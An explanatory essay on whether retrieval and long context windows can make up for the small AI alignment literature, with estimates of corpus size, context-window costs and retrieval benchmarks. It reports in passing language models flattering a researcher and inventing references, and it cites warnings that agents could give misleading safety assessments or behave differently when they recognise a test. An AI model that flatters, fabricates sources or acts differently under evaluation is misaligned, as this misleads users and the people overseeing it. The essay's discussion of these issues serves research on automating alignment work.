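# Can Retrieval and Long Context Make Up for a Small Alignment Literature in Training Data?

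## The problem of a small literature and the proposed remedy

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Its literature is young, scattered, and small compared with that of machine learning in general. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), a project that collected and analysed the field's output, found several subfields growing in parallel and attributed the field's opacity to researchers sharing ideas quickly and across many media.

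The size of this literature matters more now that many researchers hope to hand alignment work to AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, examines one such plan. The plan starts with building research agents, which are language models that use tools to write code, design evaluations, and plan, run and report experiments with little human help. Before the agents did this work, people would confirm that they were not covertly pursuing their own aims.

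Language models learn from text, however, and comparatively little has been written about alignment. Some researchers expect this shortage to hold the plan back. One reply is that the literature is small enough for a model to read the relevant parts when a task requires them.

### How a model comes to use a text

A language model processes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. A program compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. The weights come to store what researchers call parametric knowledge, which the model can use without the source text being in its input. A model tends to learn a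 subject well if the training text includes millions of pages about it, but may learn it only weakly from a few thousand.

A model can also use a text without any change to its weights if the text is in its context window. This is called in-context access. The window holds the user's question, any documents the user pastes in, search results and the answer so far, up to a maximum number of tokens. The exact wording of a paper is available to the model only while the paper is in the window. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the input before the model answers.

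Text in the context window can improve a model's predictions as well as supply facts. *In-context Learning* (Atkinson and Harsha, 2024) defines in-context learning as a fall in a model's loss, the measure of its prediction error, as its context window includes more examples of a task. The paper dates the modern study of in-context learning to GPT-3, a 2020 model that matched the best results on many language benchmarks with no extra training for them.

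Researchers disagree about why in-context learning works, and the answer affects how much a model could gain from alignment papers in its context. In *A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI*, Alfie Lamerton (2024) sorts most of the explanations into two families. Some researchers describe in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference, in which the model uses the input as evidence of which task it faces and locates a concept already stored in pretraining. Others argue that the model, while processing its input, approximates gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training, so that something like new learning takes place. Lamerton thinks that the two descriptions may be compatible and that the question remains unsettled.

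If models only locate stored concepts, a paper on an idea that pretraining barely covered might seem to be of little use to them. A reader commenting on Lamerton's review objected that a model with a strong enough grasp of the component concepts could combine them into one it had not seen in training, and Lamerton agreed that some new knowledge probably does arise that way. The objection is especially strong for alignment, because most of the field's ideas combine ordinary notions (goals, training data, deception, oversight) that general text covers well.

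### Why the shortage might matter

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) considers AI that could safely perform all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He asks why people might fail to get such work even from a system that is capable of it and is not working against them. One reason is data scarcity. Because alignment is a young field, developers have few examples of the work they want and few experts who can give feedback on new attempts. Carlsmith expects such data to matter both for making a model capable of the research and for getting a capable model to do it (elicitation).

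In an appendix, Carlsmith compares alignment research with other ways of using AI for safety, such as risk evaluation, and calls data scarcity "especially pressing" for alignment because the field is so young. Effort and money can overcome several of the other practical obstacles he lists, but he says people will have to find a way around the scarcity of data, which "could prove more fundamental".

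Carlsmith bases this short argument on the age of the field and does not measure how much data would be enough. He spends far more of the essay on another obstacle, the difficulty of telling good alignment research from bad.

Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of the field, had reported the symptom a year earlier in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024). When Demski asked language models for help with programming, the code might be junk at first, but it eventually worked if he kept pointing out the faults. When he asked about technical safety work, he got "garbage". The contrast puzzled him, since both tasks involve turning a description in ordinary language into a formal specification. Some people he consulted suggested that models had trained on much less mathematical philosophy than code. Demski thought this "might be an important factor" but was not sure.

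Demski's own account of the failures gives some reason to doubt that a small literature caused them. The models agreed with whatever he said and summarized his points back to him, which looks more like the result of training assistants to please than of a shortage of papers. Demski also acknowledged that he might be a better safety researcher than programmer, and so easier to impress with code. His experience was mostly with versions of Claude older than Claude 3, so it is poor evidence about current models.

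The shortage is also uneven across the field. One reader replied to Demski that many people who work on safety spend much of their time on fairly normal machine learning and mathematics, for which training text is plentiful. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes empirical alignment research, which experiments can check, from conceptual alignment research, such as threat models and high-level strategies, which people have to judge by thinking about it. An agent that trains a small network and measures its behaviour can draw on everything pretraining took from the wider machine learning literature, while one that tries to say what it would mean for a system to be deceptive has less to draw on. It is unclear how much this limits conceptual work, since Carlsmith already found the frontier models of 2025 decent at philosophy, and better at it than most smart undergraduates.

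### Reading on demand

In another reply to Demski's essay, the writer says that models are of limited use to alignment experts because the field is highly specialised and has little relevant training data, and that a chatbot with a searchable collection of alignment texts "partially solves this problem". The team behind AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety, built the chatbot. The team explains in *AI Safety Chatbot* (2023) that a model's training data is static, so the program looks up passages in an outside collection of books, papers and blog posts on alignment, and regularly fetches new articles from selected sources.

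The argument for retrieval and long context relies on the literature being small. A few thousand documents are a tiny share of a pretraining corpus and may do little to shape the weights, but they are quick to search, and a good part of them may fit into a large context window. Putting papers in context also gives the model access to work published after its training ended, which matters in a field that grows quickly.

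Retrieval suits one of Demski's complaints particularly well. When he asked for references on a very niche topic, the models usually made up plausible ones. He describes a language model as a good prior distribution over what people might write, so he did not regard this as a malfunction. When such a prior lacks specific information, that information should be supplied, and a search over real papers does this. Developers of research agents have also adopted this approach. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, for instance, search the literature before they propose a method.

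It is less clear how far this goes beyond looking things up. In the discussion under Demski's essay, someone working on the chatbot expected it to be useful at first mainly for finding existing knowledge, and said the team could make a version for brainstorming new ideas if people wanted one.

### A literature as information and as examples

The chatbot only partly addresses Carlsmith's worry, because a literature provides more than information. Definitions, results, and the arguments for and against a proposal can be supplied in context. But a literature also provides many worked examples, which show what good research looks like. When Carlsmith writes of scarce data, he means these examples and expert feedback, which is mostly not in the papers. Demski also wanted expert feedback. He hoped safety researchers would spend a lot of time correcting models, partly to refine the models' knowledge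 and partly to train them to converse in ways useful for research.

Models became good at programming by training on an enormous number of programs. A manual in the context window helps a lot with an unfamiliar library, but nobody would expect it to replace that training. If alignment research is like programming in this respect, retrieving relevant papers would help a model but wouldn't make up for having few of them to train on.

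*Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment*, an essay in the philosophy of science, explicitly treats the field's literature as training examples. It borrows Thomas Kuhn's idea that a mature science has exemplary problems and a shared sense of what counts as a solution. The essay proposes testing whether alignment has reached that stage by training AI alignment researchers on the existing research. If they turn out badly, either the models are not yet capable enough or the data are of low quality, and the author suspects some of both. In a small field, the data could also be good but too scarce, and the proposed test could not distinguish this from the other two explanations.

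The same essay predicts that research taste will be hard to reduce to instructions for a machine, but says AI systems might still learn it from training data, much as human scientists learn it from their training. That would be a reason to think reading on demand cannot supply everything.

Training does affect a model differently from a paper in its context window, which influences only the work it was supplied for. Demski noticed that Claude kept bringing up Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, as the answer to whatever alignment problem he raised. He took this for a side effect of teaching the model a few facts about itself. Another reader thought the method itself had directly instilled the enthusiasm, so the episode provides little evidence about how much text such a change requires. Under either explanation, training had changed what Claude brought up unasked, in conversations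 that had nothing to do with the method.

Context can also supply examples, not just information. Models can learn from examples in context, and a user can fill the window with ten excellent papers and the critical reviews they received. It is uncertain whether ten cases are enough for a model to learn a standard of quality that it might have learned from ten thousand in training. Neither context nor training resolves a further difficulty in alignment. As Carlsmith points out, people in the field disagree about which existing research is good, so there are no agreed ratings for the examples.

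### Recall, application and judgement

"Using the literature" can mean at least three things, and a remedy that works for one may fail for another. Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot to fetch red boxes, and every red box in the training warehouse happens to be the heaviest on its shelf. In a new warehouse, where the red boxes are light, the robot steers and lifts as well as before but fetches heavy blue boxes. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Now suppose someone asks a language model to design a test for goal misgeneralization in a customer complaints assistant that nobody has examined yet.

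Recall means stating what the literature says. The model would have to define goal misgeneralization correctly, distinguish it from a plain loss of skill, and report which tests other researchers have run and how they came out. All of that is written down somewhere, so finding the right passages and reading them faithfully could be enough.

Application means using the literature's concepts on a new problem. The papers on robots don't mention this assistant, so the model would have to work out which goals would have led to the same behaviour in the assistant's training. If solving the customer's problem and pleasing the customer always went together in training, those are two candidates. The model would then need cases where the assistant can achieve one without the other, such as a customer who would happily take a refund and keep using a dangerous heater. It would also need a control to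 show that the assistant can still recognise a dangerous heater, because otherwise a failure might only mean that the assistant had lost that skill.

Judgement is the ability to choose good questions and tell good work from bad. Suppose the model has produced ten designs that all satisfy the definition. Judgement is needed to decide which is worth a month of work, whether a positive result could just mean that the assistant misread the complaint, and whether findings about refunds apply to the systems people are worried about. Published papers help less with these decisions than one might hope, because they usually present the design the researchers kept and leave out the ones they dropped.

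David Demitri Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly automating the technical execution of alignment research, and that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. He thinks AI can help brainstorm precise questions but cannot yet replace human judgement about whether a question captures the right concern, and he thought this unlikely to change within 18 months. This is one researcher's forecast, but if he is right about the bottleneck, perfect recall of every alignment paper would not remove it.

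Errors of judgement are also harder to catch. Anyone can check a definition against its source paper, but a badly chosen test can run without errors and give a reassuring but meaningless result. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research involves many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, so agents could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" even without intending sabotage.

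## How large the alignment literature is and how much of it fits in a model's input

Whether a model could read the whole alignment literature at once depends on how many documents there are, how long they are and how large the context window is.

### The count of 2022

The most detailed count of the alignment literature is more than four years old. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) gathered 707 alignment papers from arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers, and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site. Blogs, reports, books, wikis, newsletter summaries and transcripts of talks brought the alignment total to 6,062 items. For comparison, they also collected 28,252 posts from LessWrong, a broader forum on rationality, philosophy and AI, and 7,300 other papers: 1,679 AI papers that alignment papers cite, 1,000 from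 a search for "quantum", and 4,621 that a classifier had picked out as relevant to alignment.

The dataset totals 89,240,129 tokens, or about 54 million words. Kirchner and colleagues print this total beneath all the rows of their source table, including the comparison material, and do not say which rows it covers. It is very unlikely to cover every row in full. If a LessWrong post averages 1,300 words, the LessWrong posts alone make up about 61 million tokens, and 7,300 papers of 12,000 tokens each would add another 88 million. The alignment rows alone are also very unlikely to account for the total, because their 6,062 items would have to average 8,800 words, and nearly three quarters of them are forum posts, blog entries, wiki pages and newsletter summaries, which are mostly much shorter.

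So the total probably includes a lot of text that is not about alignment. A rough estimate for the alignment rows alone is 31 million tokens, assuming averages of 12,000 tokens for a paper or report, 2,500 for a post or blog entry, 10,000 for a transcript, 150,000 for a book and 1,000 for a wiki page or summary. None of these averages comes from the dataset, and an error in the first two would change the estimate most.

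A model with a one-million-token window would need about 89 windows to read the whole dataset. At $10 per million input tokens, one pass would cost about $892. The alignment rows would take 31 windows and cost $310. On the same assumptions, the core of the field (the 707 papers and 2,138 forum posts) comes to 13.8 million tokens, which would take 14 windows and cost $138.

### Growth since 2022

Kirchner and colleagues found that the number of alignment articles published each year on the Alignment Forum and arXiv grew from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, although the forum opened only in 2018. Even if output had stayed at 400 a year through 2026, split evenly between papers and posts, the core would have gained another 13 million tokens and roughly doubled.

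The best guide to the literature's present size is the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which volunteers at AISafety.info maintain as the successor to the 2022 collection. It has 14,271 documents and takes up about 472 megabytes, or about 118 million tokens at four characters per token. This estimate is slightly too high because the file also stores authors, summaries and other details. The dataset has a third more text than the 2022 collection, even though it includes only selected posts from LessWrong. The maintainers give no date for their count, so the dataset may have grown since.

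LessWrong as a whole is much larger. By May 2026 it had almost 46,000 posts and more than 900,000 comments, with about 61 million words in the posts and 96 million in the comments. Most of this has little to do with alignment. But the comments are easy to overlook when counting the literature, and in this field they often contain the objections, as the replies to Demski's essay do.

Reviewers have had trouble keeping up with the literature. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* processed every alignment paper on arXiv and every Alignment Forum post, then organised some 800 links into a "list of lists". The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and still called the result "too long to read". The linked texts would total 9.6 million tokens if they were all papers, or 2 million if they were all posts. One year's selected work would therefore need between two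 and ten context windows of a million tokens each.

Machine learning as a whole produces far more text than alignment research. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. At 12,000 tokens each, those papers contain over 60 million tokens, more than four times the alignment core of 2022. Pretraining corpora are orders of magnitude larger still. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. The current alignment dataset, at 118 million tokens, would make up about one token in 127,000 of such a corpus. Copies and quotations elsewhere on the web would raise that share somewhat, but it would remain tiny.

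### Window sizes and prices

The leading developers all offer models with context windows of about a million tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable widely available model, has a window of one million, as do the company's cheaper current models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 與 Claude Mythos 5.1*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a slightly larger window of 1,050,000 tokens, but TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives a maximum input of 922,000. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, according to AI Toolbox (2026).

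Context windows with the same number of tokens hold different amounts of text, because each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page puts one million tokens at roughly 555,000 words or 2.5 million characters, whereas the company's older models fitted about 750,000 words into the same number. A one-million-token window therefore holds about a quarter less text on a current Claude model than on the older ones, and the same price per million tokens buys about a quarter less text. Gemini models average about four characters per token, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*.

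Anthropic and OpenAI both now charge $8 per million tokens of new input to their top models, down from $10 for the previous versions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). If a request to GPT-6.2 Astra exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price for the whole request, a rule that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page also gives for the previous model. Google charges $4 per million input tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon from December 2026, with no separate rate for long inputs, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

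The table applies these figures to the 14,271 documents of the current dataset, on the assumption that Fable 5.2 has the same tokenizer as Fable 5.1 and that GPT-6.2 Astra, like Gemini, averages four characters per token. The prices for GPT-6.2 Astra are the doubled ones because a full window is well over the threshold.

| Model | Largest input (tokens) | New input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens | Windows for the dataset | One pass |
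| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | $8 | $0.20 | 189 | $1,509 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 922,000 | $16 | $0.80 | 128 | $1,887 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | $4 | $0.20 | 113 | $472 |

All three developers halve the price of batch jobs, which they run when they have spare capacity. Splitting the text into about 434 requests of just under 272,000 tokens would avoid GPT-6.2 Astra's surcharge and bring the cost of the pass down to about $943. Anthropic's smallest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, starts at ten cents per million tokens. At that rate, it could read everything for about $19 if it has the same tokenizer, but it is a much weaker model. Even the highest of these sums is small compared with a researcher's monthly salary, so money does not prevent a model from reading the literature once.

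Repeated reading could become expensive. A research agent works in many steps, and the program sends the model the entire input again at each one. With a full window of papers and 500 steps, Fable 5.2 would cost about $4,000 at the price for new input. Developers therefore offer caching. The first time the model processes a text, the developer stores the intermediate results, and later requests that begin with the same text reuse them for $0.20 per million tokens. At that price, the same 500 steps cost about $100, plus a somewhat higher charge for the first reading and the charge for the model's output.

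Cached results expire after five minutes or an hour on Fable 5.1, depending on what the user pays, and after 30 minutes or 12 hours on GPT-6.2 Astra. Caching also requires the opening text to stay the same, so it suits a fixed reading list at the start of every request better than a search tool, which puts different passages into the input for each question.

### What fits at once

On the assumptions above, one window holds about 80 papers or 400 forum posts, minus room for the question and answer. If the assumed averages are based on the usual three quarters of a word per token, only about 60 papers fit with Claude's current tokenizer.

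A reading list of thirty papers comes to 360,000 tokens, which fits easily in a model's input. Reading it with Fable 5.2 costs about $3 the first time and seven cents again from the cache. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the list would exceed the threshold at which the price doubles and would cost nearly $6. A list of 22 papers would stay under that threshold.

A single research agenda, a line of work that develops one method or idea, generally fits in a model's input too. Arb Research's review lists 18 outputs for 2025 on unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. At 12,000 tokens each, they total 216,000 tokens. The review lists 12 outputs, or 144,000 tokens, on methods that use existing models to help align later ones. These lists are selective, and an agenda that produced as much as unlearning every year would fill a window in under five years. Still,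 someone could paste most of the important work on one such topic into a model's input.

Some subfields of alignment research are too large to fit in a window of one million tokens, and already were in 2022. Kirchner and colleagues sorted the articles they had collected by similarity of content and got five clusters of between 383 and 988 articles. Even if every article were only as long as a short forum post, four of the five clusters would exceed one million tokens. The largest, on the conceptual foundations of alignment, would take up at least 2.5 million.

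A user can split the field across many windows and have the model read them in turn or in parallel, but each reading then covers only part of the field. If a proposal is in the third window and the best objection to it is in the eleventh, no single reading includes both. The usual workaround is to have the model take notes on each window and then read all the notes together, but the notes have to be short. Fitting the 2022 core into one window would mean reducing a 12,000-token paper to about 860 tokens. Fitting the current dataset would mean reducing it to about 100 tokens, half the length of a typical abstract. Notes of that size can record that a paper exists and roughly what it found, but they leave out the experimental details and most of the argument.

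Accuracy on many tasks falls as the input gets longer, so a model may not be able to use all the text that fits in its context window well. For anything larger than a single research agenda, a person or a system therefore has to choose what to include.

### Where the field ends

All these figures depend on what counts as alignment research, and the choice can change the total several times over. Arb Research's review defines it fairly narrowly, as technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended effects. The review excludes misuse, policy, strategy, AI rights and general tests of capability, among other things. A model helping with a threat model or a plan for overseeing AI systems could easily need papers from several of those areas.

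Kirchner and colleagues tested the boundary more directly by training a classifier to tell the alignment papers they had chosen by hand from the other papers that those cite. They then ran it on arXiv's entire artificial intelligence section and accepted everything that scored above 75%, which yielded the 4,621 additional papers. Adding them to the 707 multiplies the number of alignment papers by more than seven and raises the core from 14 windows to 69. But given one alignment paper and one paper from the comparison group, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher only about three times in four, so many of the 4,621 may be ordinary AI papers that use similar words. The researchers also set the threshold by looking at the scores and inspecting individual papers, and another reasonable threshold would have produced a different number.

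The alignment literature is hard to measure partly because much of it is also machine learning research. Arb Research's review includes a study of how language models do addition from examples in their input, which would fit in at any machine learning conference. It also has a large category for adjusting a model's outputs through further training. The reviewers estimate that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people work on this, mostly in the teams that turn raw models into products. Counting everything those teams draw on would add much of the literature on training language models, which is far too large for any model's context window.

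The overlap is less of a problem for reading on demand than for counting, because a model needs mainstream papers in its input mainly for recent results and exact details. Kirchner and colleagues found that applied work tended to appear on arXiv and theoretical work on the Alignment Forum. In 2022 the Forum had 2,138 posts, or about 5.3 million tokens at the assumed average length. The part of the literature that general text covers least was therefore also the smaller part, though it would still take five or six windows to read.

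Some of the field's thinking is not in any dataset. Kirchner and colleagues mention informal talks, instant messages and manuscripts that researchers share only semi-publicly. Arb Research left privately circulated documents out of its review and estimated that relying on public information put the review "off by some additional unknown factor". A larger context window would not help, because nobody outside those circles has the text to put into it.

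## How retrieval finds the right passages, and when it misses them

When the literature is too large for a model's input, a search program usually chooses what goes in, so the model doesn't see any relevant paper that the search misses.

### From a collection to a few passages

The program first splits every document into passages, because a whole paper takes up a lot of the context window and a single relevant paragraph in it would be hard to match. The AISafety.info chatbot cuts its texts into fixed-size pieces, according to *AI Safety Chatbot*. Splitting the current alignment dataset into 500-token passages would yield about 236,000 of them. Fixed-size cuts are simple, but they can separate a definition from the paragraph that qualifies it.

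An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers (often between one and four thousand of them). Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The program stores these vectors in advance. When a question arrives, the same model embeds it, and the program ranks the passages by cosine similarity, the measure that *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) and most other work on embeddings use. For a question vector q and a passage vector d, it is

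cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it means that only direction affects the score. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

Keyword search is older and matches the words themselves. BM25, the standard method, scores a passage higher the more often it contains the words of the question. It gives rare words more weight and lowers the scores of long passages. Keyword search is good at finding an exact term, such as the name of a method, which an embedding may not distinguish from similar terms. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results.

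Both searches are fast because most of the computation happens before anyone asks a question. A reranker is a slower model that processes the question together with each of the best candidates, perhaps a hundred, and reorders them. It can detect that a passage mentions goal misgeneralization only in passing, but it cannot recover a passage that the first search left out.

Finally, the program adds the top k passages to the model's input, along with the question and any instructions about citing sources. Ten passages of 500 tokens each fill half a percent of a one-million-token window, so a user with a current model can set k much higher. However, irrelevant passages may distract the model.

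### Letting the model search

In agentic search, the model writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again. NVIDIA's *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes a typical version. The model has a tool that takes a query and a number k and returns the top k passages. It plans, then searches repeatedly, rephrasing the query or breaking it into simpler ones, until it submits a ranked list of the documents it considers relevant. If it runs out of steps first, the program merges the rankings from all its searches.

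A model working on the test for goal misgeneralization in a customer complaints assistant might start by searching for "goal misgeneralization in language models" and find a passage that calls the unwanted goal a proxy. It could then search for proxy goals in assistants trained on customer ratings, a query it had no reason to write before reading that passage.

Some agents search the raw text instead of vectors, using commands that return every line containing a given string. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) compared the two approaches on 100 hard questions over 100,000 documents, with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent's model. An agent limited to embedding search answered 55% of the questions correctly. One that matched strings reached 78%, but needed 99 tool calls per question. The best agent used embeddings to decide which files to scan first and which matches to show the model, reaching 84%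 with 24 calls.

String matching gets slower and less reliable as a collection grows, so it works well for a small literature of about 14,000 documents. However, the questions in this comparison have answers that a judge can mark right or wrong. Conceptual questions about alignment often lack a distinctive name or phrase to match.

### Knowing what to ask for

All of these methods need a query, and whoever writes it has to guess the wording of the relevant papers. This is difficult in alignment because related ideas go by different names. Someone who searches for "goal misgeneralization" may miss older discussions of "inner misalignment", in which a system ends up with a different goal from the one its training was meant to instil. The two terms are not exact synonyms, but arguments about one often apply to the other. Work on the complaints assistant might also appear under Goodhart's law,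 the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, because customer ratings are such a measure.

Embeddings can match terms across these vocabularies if the embedding model has learned that the terms are related. But embedding models are trained on as little alignment writing as other models, so the shortage of training data that retrieval is supposed to remedy can also weaken retrieval.

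It can also weaken the queries. Some systems have a language model write a hypothetical answer and then look for passages that resemble it. INF, a developer of search models, avoids this technique because a model without the relevant knowledge may invent an answer that steers the search towards misleading content.

Sometimes the relevant text and the problem have no words in common. Alignment writers often compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children and produced people who want sweet food and use contraception. An essay on that comparison is directly relevant to the complaints assistant, because it explains why rewarding one thing can instil a desire for another. But the essay wouldn't mention refunds or customers, and might not even mention AI systems that answer questions. A researcher could find it in seconds, but would only think to look for it if they already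 knew the argument.

### Search that needs reasoning

*BRIGHT*, by Su, Yen and colleagues, is the best-known benchmark for searches in which matching words or topics is not enough. Its 1,385 questions come from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and from programming and mathematics problems. The right passages include web pages that good answers link to and solved problems that use the same theorem.

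BRIGHT measures retrieval with nDCG@10, which counts only the first ten results. A relevant passage at rank i earns 1 / log₂(i + 1) points, and the score is the total as a percentage of the highest total possible. If a question has a single relevant passage, a system scores 100 for ranking it first, 50 for ranking it third and 0 for leaving it out of the top ten. An embedding model that led a general leaderboard with 59.0 scored only 18.3 on BRIGHT.

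Scores have risen quickly since then. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) reports a best score of about 46 at the end of August 2025. INF's system reached 63.4 that December and still ranked first in March 2026.

| System | How it searches | BRIGHT score | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | Keywords from the original question | 14.5 | Su and colleagues |
| BM25 with GPT-4 | Keywords from GPT-4's reasoning about the question | 27.0 | Su and colleagues |
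| NVIDIA's embedding model | One embedding search | 38.3 | NVIDIA |
| The same model with Claude Opus 4.5 | Agentic search, about 12 searches per question | 50.9 | NVIDIA |
| INF-X-Retriever | A language model rewrites the question, then one embedding search | 63.4 | INF |

Much of the improvement comes from reasoning about the question before searching. GPT-4's reasoning nearly doubled the score of BM25, a search method from the 1990s. In *Learning When to Think* (2026), rewritten queries also helped a range of search methods, keyword search most of all. Reranking seems to add less. In *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026), the best dedicated commercial rerankers averaged 23.5 on BRIGHT, though that score also depends on the initial search whose results they reorder.

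INF's lead may not carry over to alignment. When NVIDIA tested INF's rewriting method on a benchmark of business documents, the method lowered the score slightly, from 64.4 to 62.3, while NVIDIA's agent raised it to 69.2. NVIDIA was promoting its own agent, but the comparison suggests that INF's rewriting is partly tailored to questions like BRIGHT's. The agent's performance also depends heavily on its model. It scored 41.3 with the weaker gpt-oss-120b in place of Opus 4.5, so today's stronger models would probably do better than 50.9.

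Agentic search takes far more time and compute than a single search. On BRIGHT, NVIDIA's agent took 148 seconds per question, compared with about a tenth of a second for the embedding model alone. The agent's input totaled roughly 900,000 tokens per question, almost a full context window, though much of this was probably text resent at each step.

BRIGHT's labels are imperfect too. In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) first found that a considerable share of the passages for its StackExchange questions were only weakly related to the question, then had experts re-examine them. A perfect search might therefore score well below 100.

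The evolution essay is a harder case than most of those in BRIGHT. The "oblique queries" in *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) are closer to it, because the property that makes a text relevant hardly shows in the text's wording. One task is to search half a million chatbot conversations for a particular kind of failure that the conversation may never mention. Another is to find mathematics problems that can be solved with the same kind of proof as a given problem but come from a different area of mathematics.

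Every search system did poorly on all five tasks, often scoring close to zero. GPT-5.2 reliably picked out the relevant texts when the researchers put them into a large pool of similar ones, but the search systems rarely retrieved those texts for it.

The benchmark is hard partly because its queries deliberately avoid the wording of the texts they are meant to find. In three of the tasks, related GPT models produced the relevance labels, which may have raised GPT-5.2's scores. This cannot fully explain GPT-5.2's lead, because it also did far better than the best embedding model at finding passages from Congressional hearings, where the right answer was known in advance.

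Tchuindjo and colleagues built the benchmark by having a model read every text once and note its hidden property, such as the type of failure, and then grouping the texts by these notes. A similar method could help make up for a small literature. A model could read all 14,271 documents of the alignment dataset and note what each argument assumes and which kinds of system it applies to. Later searches would compare a new problem with the notes as well as the texts. One such pass is affordable at current prices, but somebody has to decide beforehand which properties to note, as Tchuindjo and colleagues did by hand.

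### What a single vector can represent

Some failures of embedding search have a mathematical cause. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that vectors of a given length cannot return every possible combination of documents. Suppose a collection has n passages, and for every possible set of k passages there must be some query that ranks exactly those k first. Suppose also that the k passages must beat all the others by a similarity gap of at least 2γ. Then the number of dimensions d, which is the length of each vector, must satisfy

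d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k passages. The proof is geometric. Each set needs its own query vector, the gap forces these query vectors apart, and only a limited number of well-separated points fit on a sphere in d dimensions.

The theorem is not much of an obstacle for a collection the size of the alignment literature. With γ at 0.1, a value Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, being able to return any set of ten passages requires at least 42 dimensions for a collection of 100,000 passages and 52 for a million. The embedding models they tested have 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions. The bound exceeds 2,000 only if a search of 100,000 passages must be able to return any set of a thousand.

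Actual embedding models fail much earlier. Weller and colleagues showed this with LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like. Its 1,000 queries take the form "who likes X", and each has two correct answers. The queries are hard because their answers cover nearly every possible pair from a group of 46 people. The best embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct descriptions into their top hundred results. They could not fully solve a version with only the 46 descriptions, even when allowed twenty results. When the researchers fitted vectors directly to the answers, 12 dimensions were enough for the small version, so the models' failure there must come from how they learn to represent text.

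BM25 scored almost perfectly on LIMIT because the queries and descriptions used the same words. When the researchers replaced the words for the things people liked with synonyms in the small version, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and the score of Qwen3, a leading embedding model, fell by 38.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them in one input with all 46 original descriptions.

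Alignment researchers could easily ask for combinations like those in LIMIT. For example, they might want experiments that detect a wrong goal, use a language model and check for lost skill. Only a handful of papers meet all three conditions, and they may have little else in common. Keyword search may fail because the papers use different words, and embedding search may return papers that meet only one condition. It is safer to run both searches, retrieve many candidates and have a language model read them.

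### How misses add up

A design for the complaints assistant's test is likely to draw on several passages. Suppose it needs five:

- the definition of goal misgeneralization;
- an earlier experiment with a control for lost skill;
- an argument, made under the name of inner misalignment, that good behaviour in training does not settle which goal a system has learned;
- a study of assistants that flatter their users;
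- a warning that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

If a search finds each passage independently with probability 0.9, it finds all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To find all five 90% of the time, it would have to find each one about 98% of the time. A miss would not be obvious, either. Without the second passage, for example, the model could still write a fluent design that has no control.

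Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because a query in the wrong vocabulary can miss three of the five passages at once, while a well-chosen one may find them all. A second search therefore helps only if its query differs enough from the first. If the second search had an independent 90% chance of finding each passage, the probability of finding all five across both searches would rise to 95%, but a light rephrasing in the same vocabulary would raise it much less.

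Many questions need several pieces of evidence. Experts working with Zhao and colleagues split each of 739 StackExchange questions into the points a sound answer must cover, and found an average of 3.7 points and seven relevant passages per question. BM25 did badly in single searches but became competitive with embedding models when an agent searched in rounds. The agent's follow-up queries used wording closer to that of the passages. In individual cases, agents with weaker search tools also tended to speculate and to reuse passages of little value.

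### Search over scientific papers

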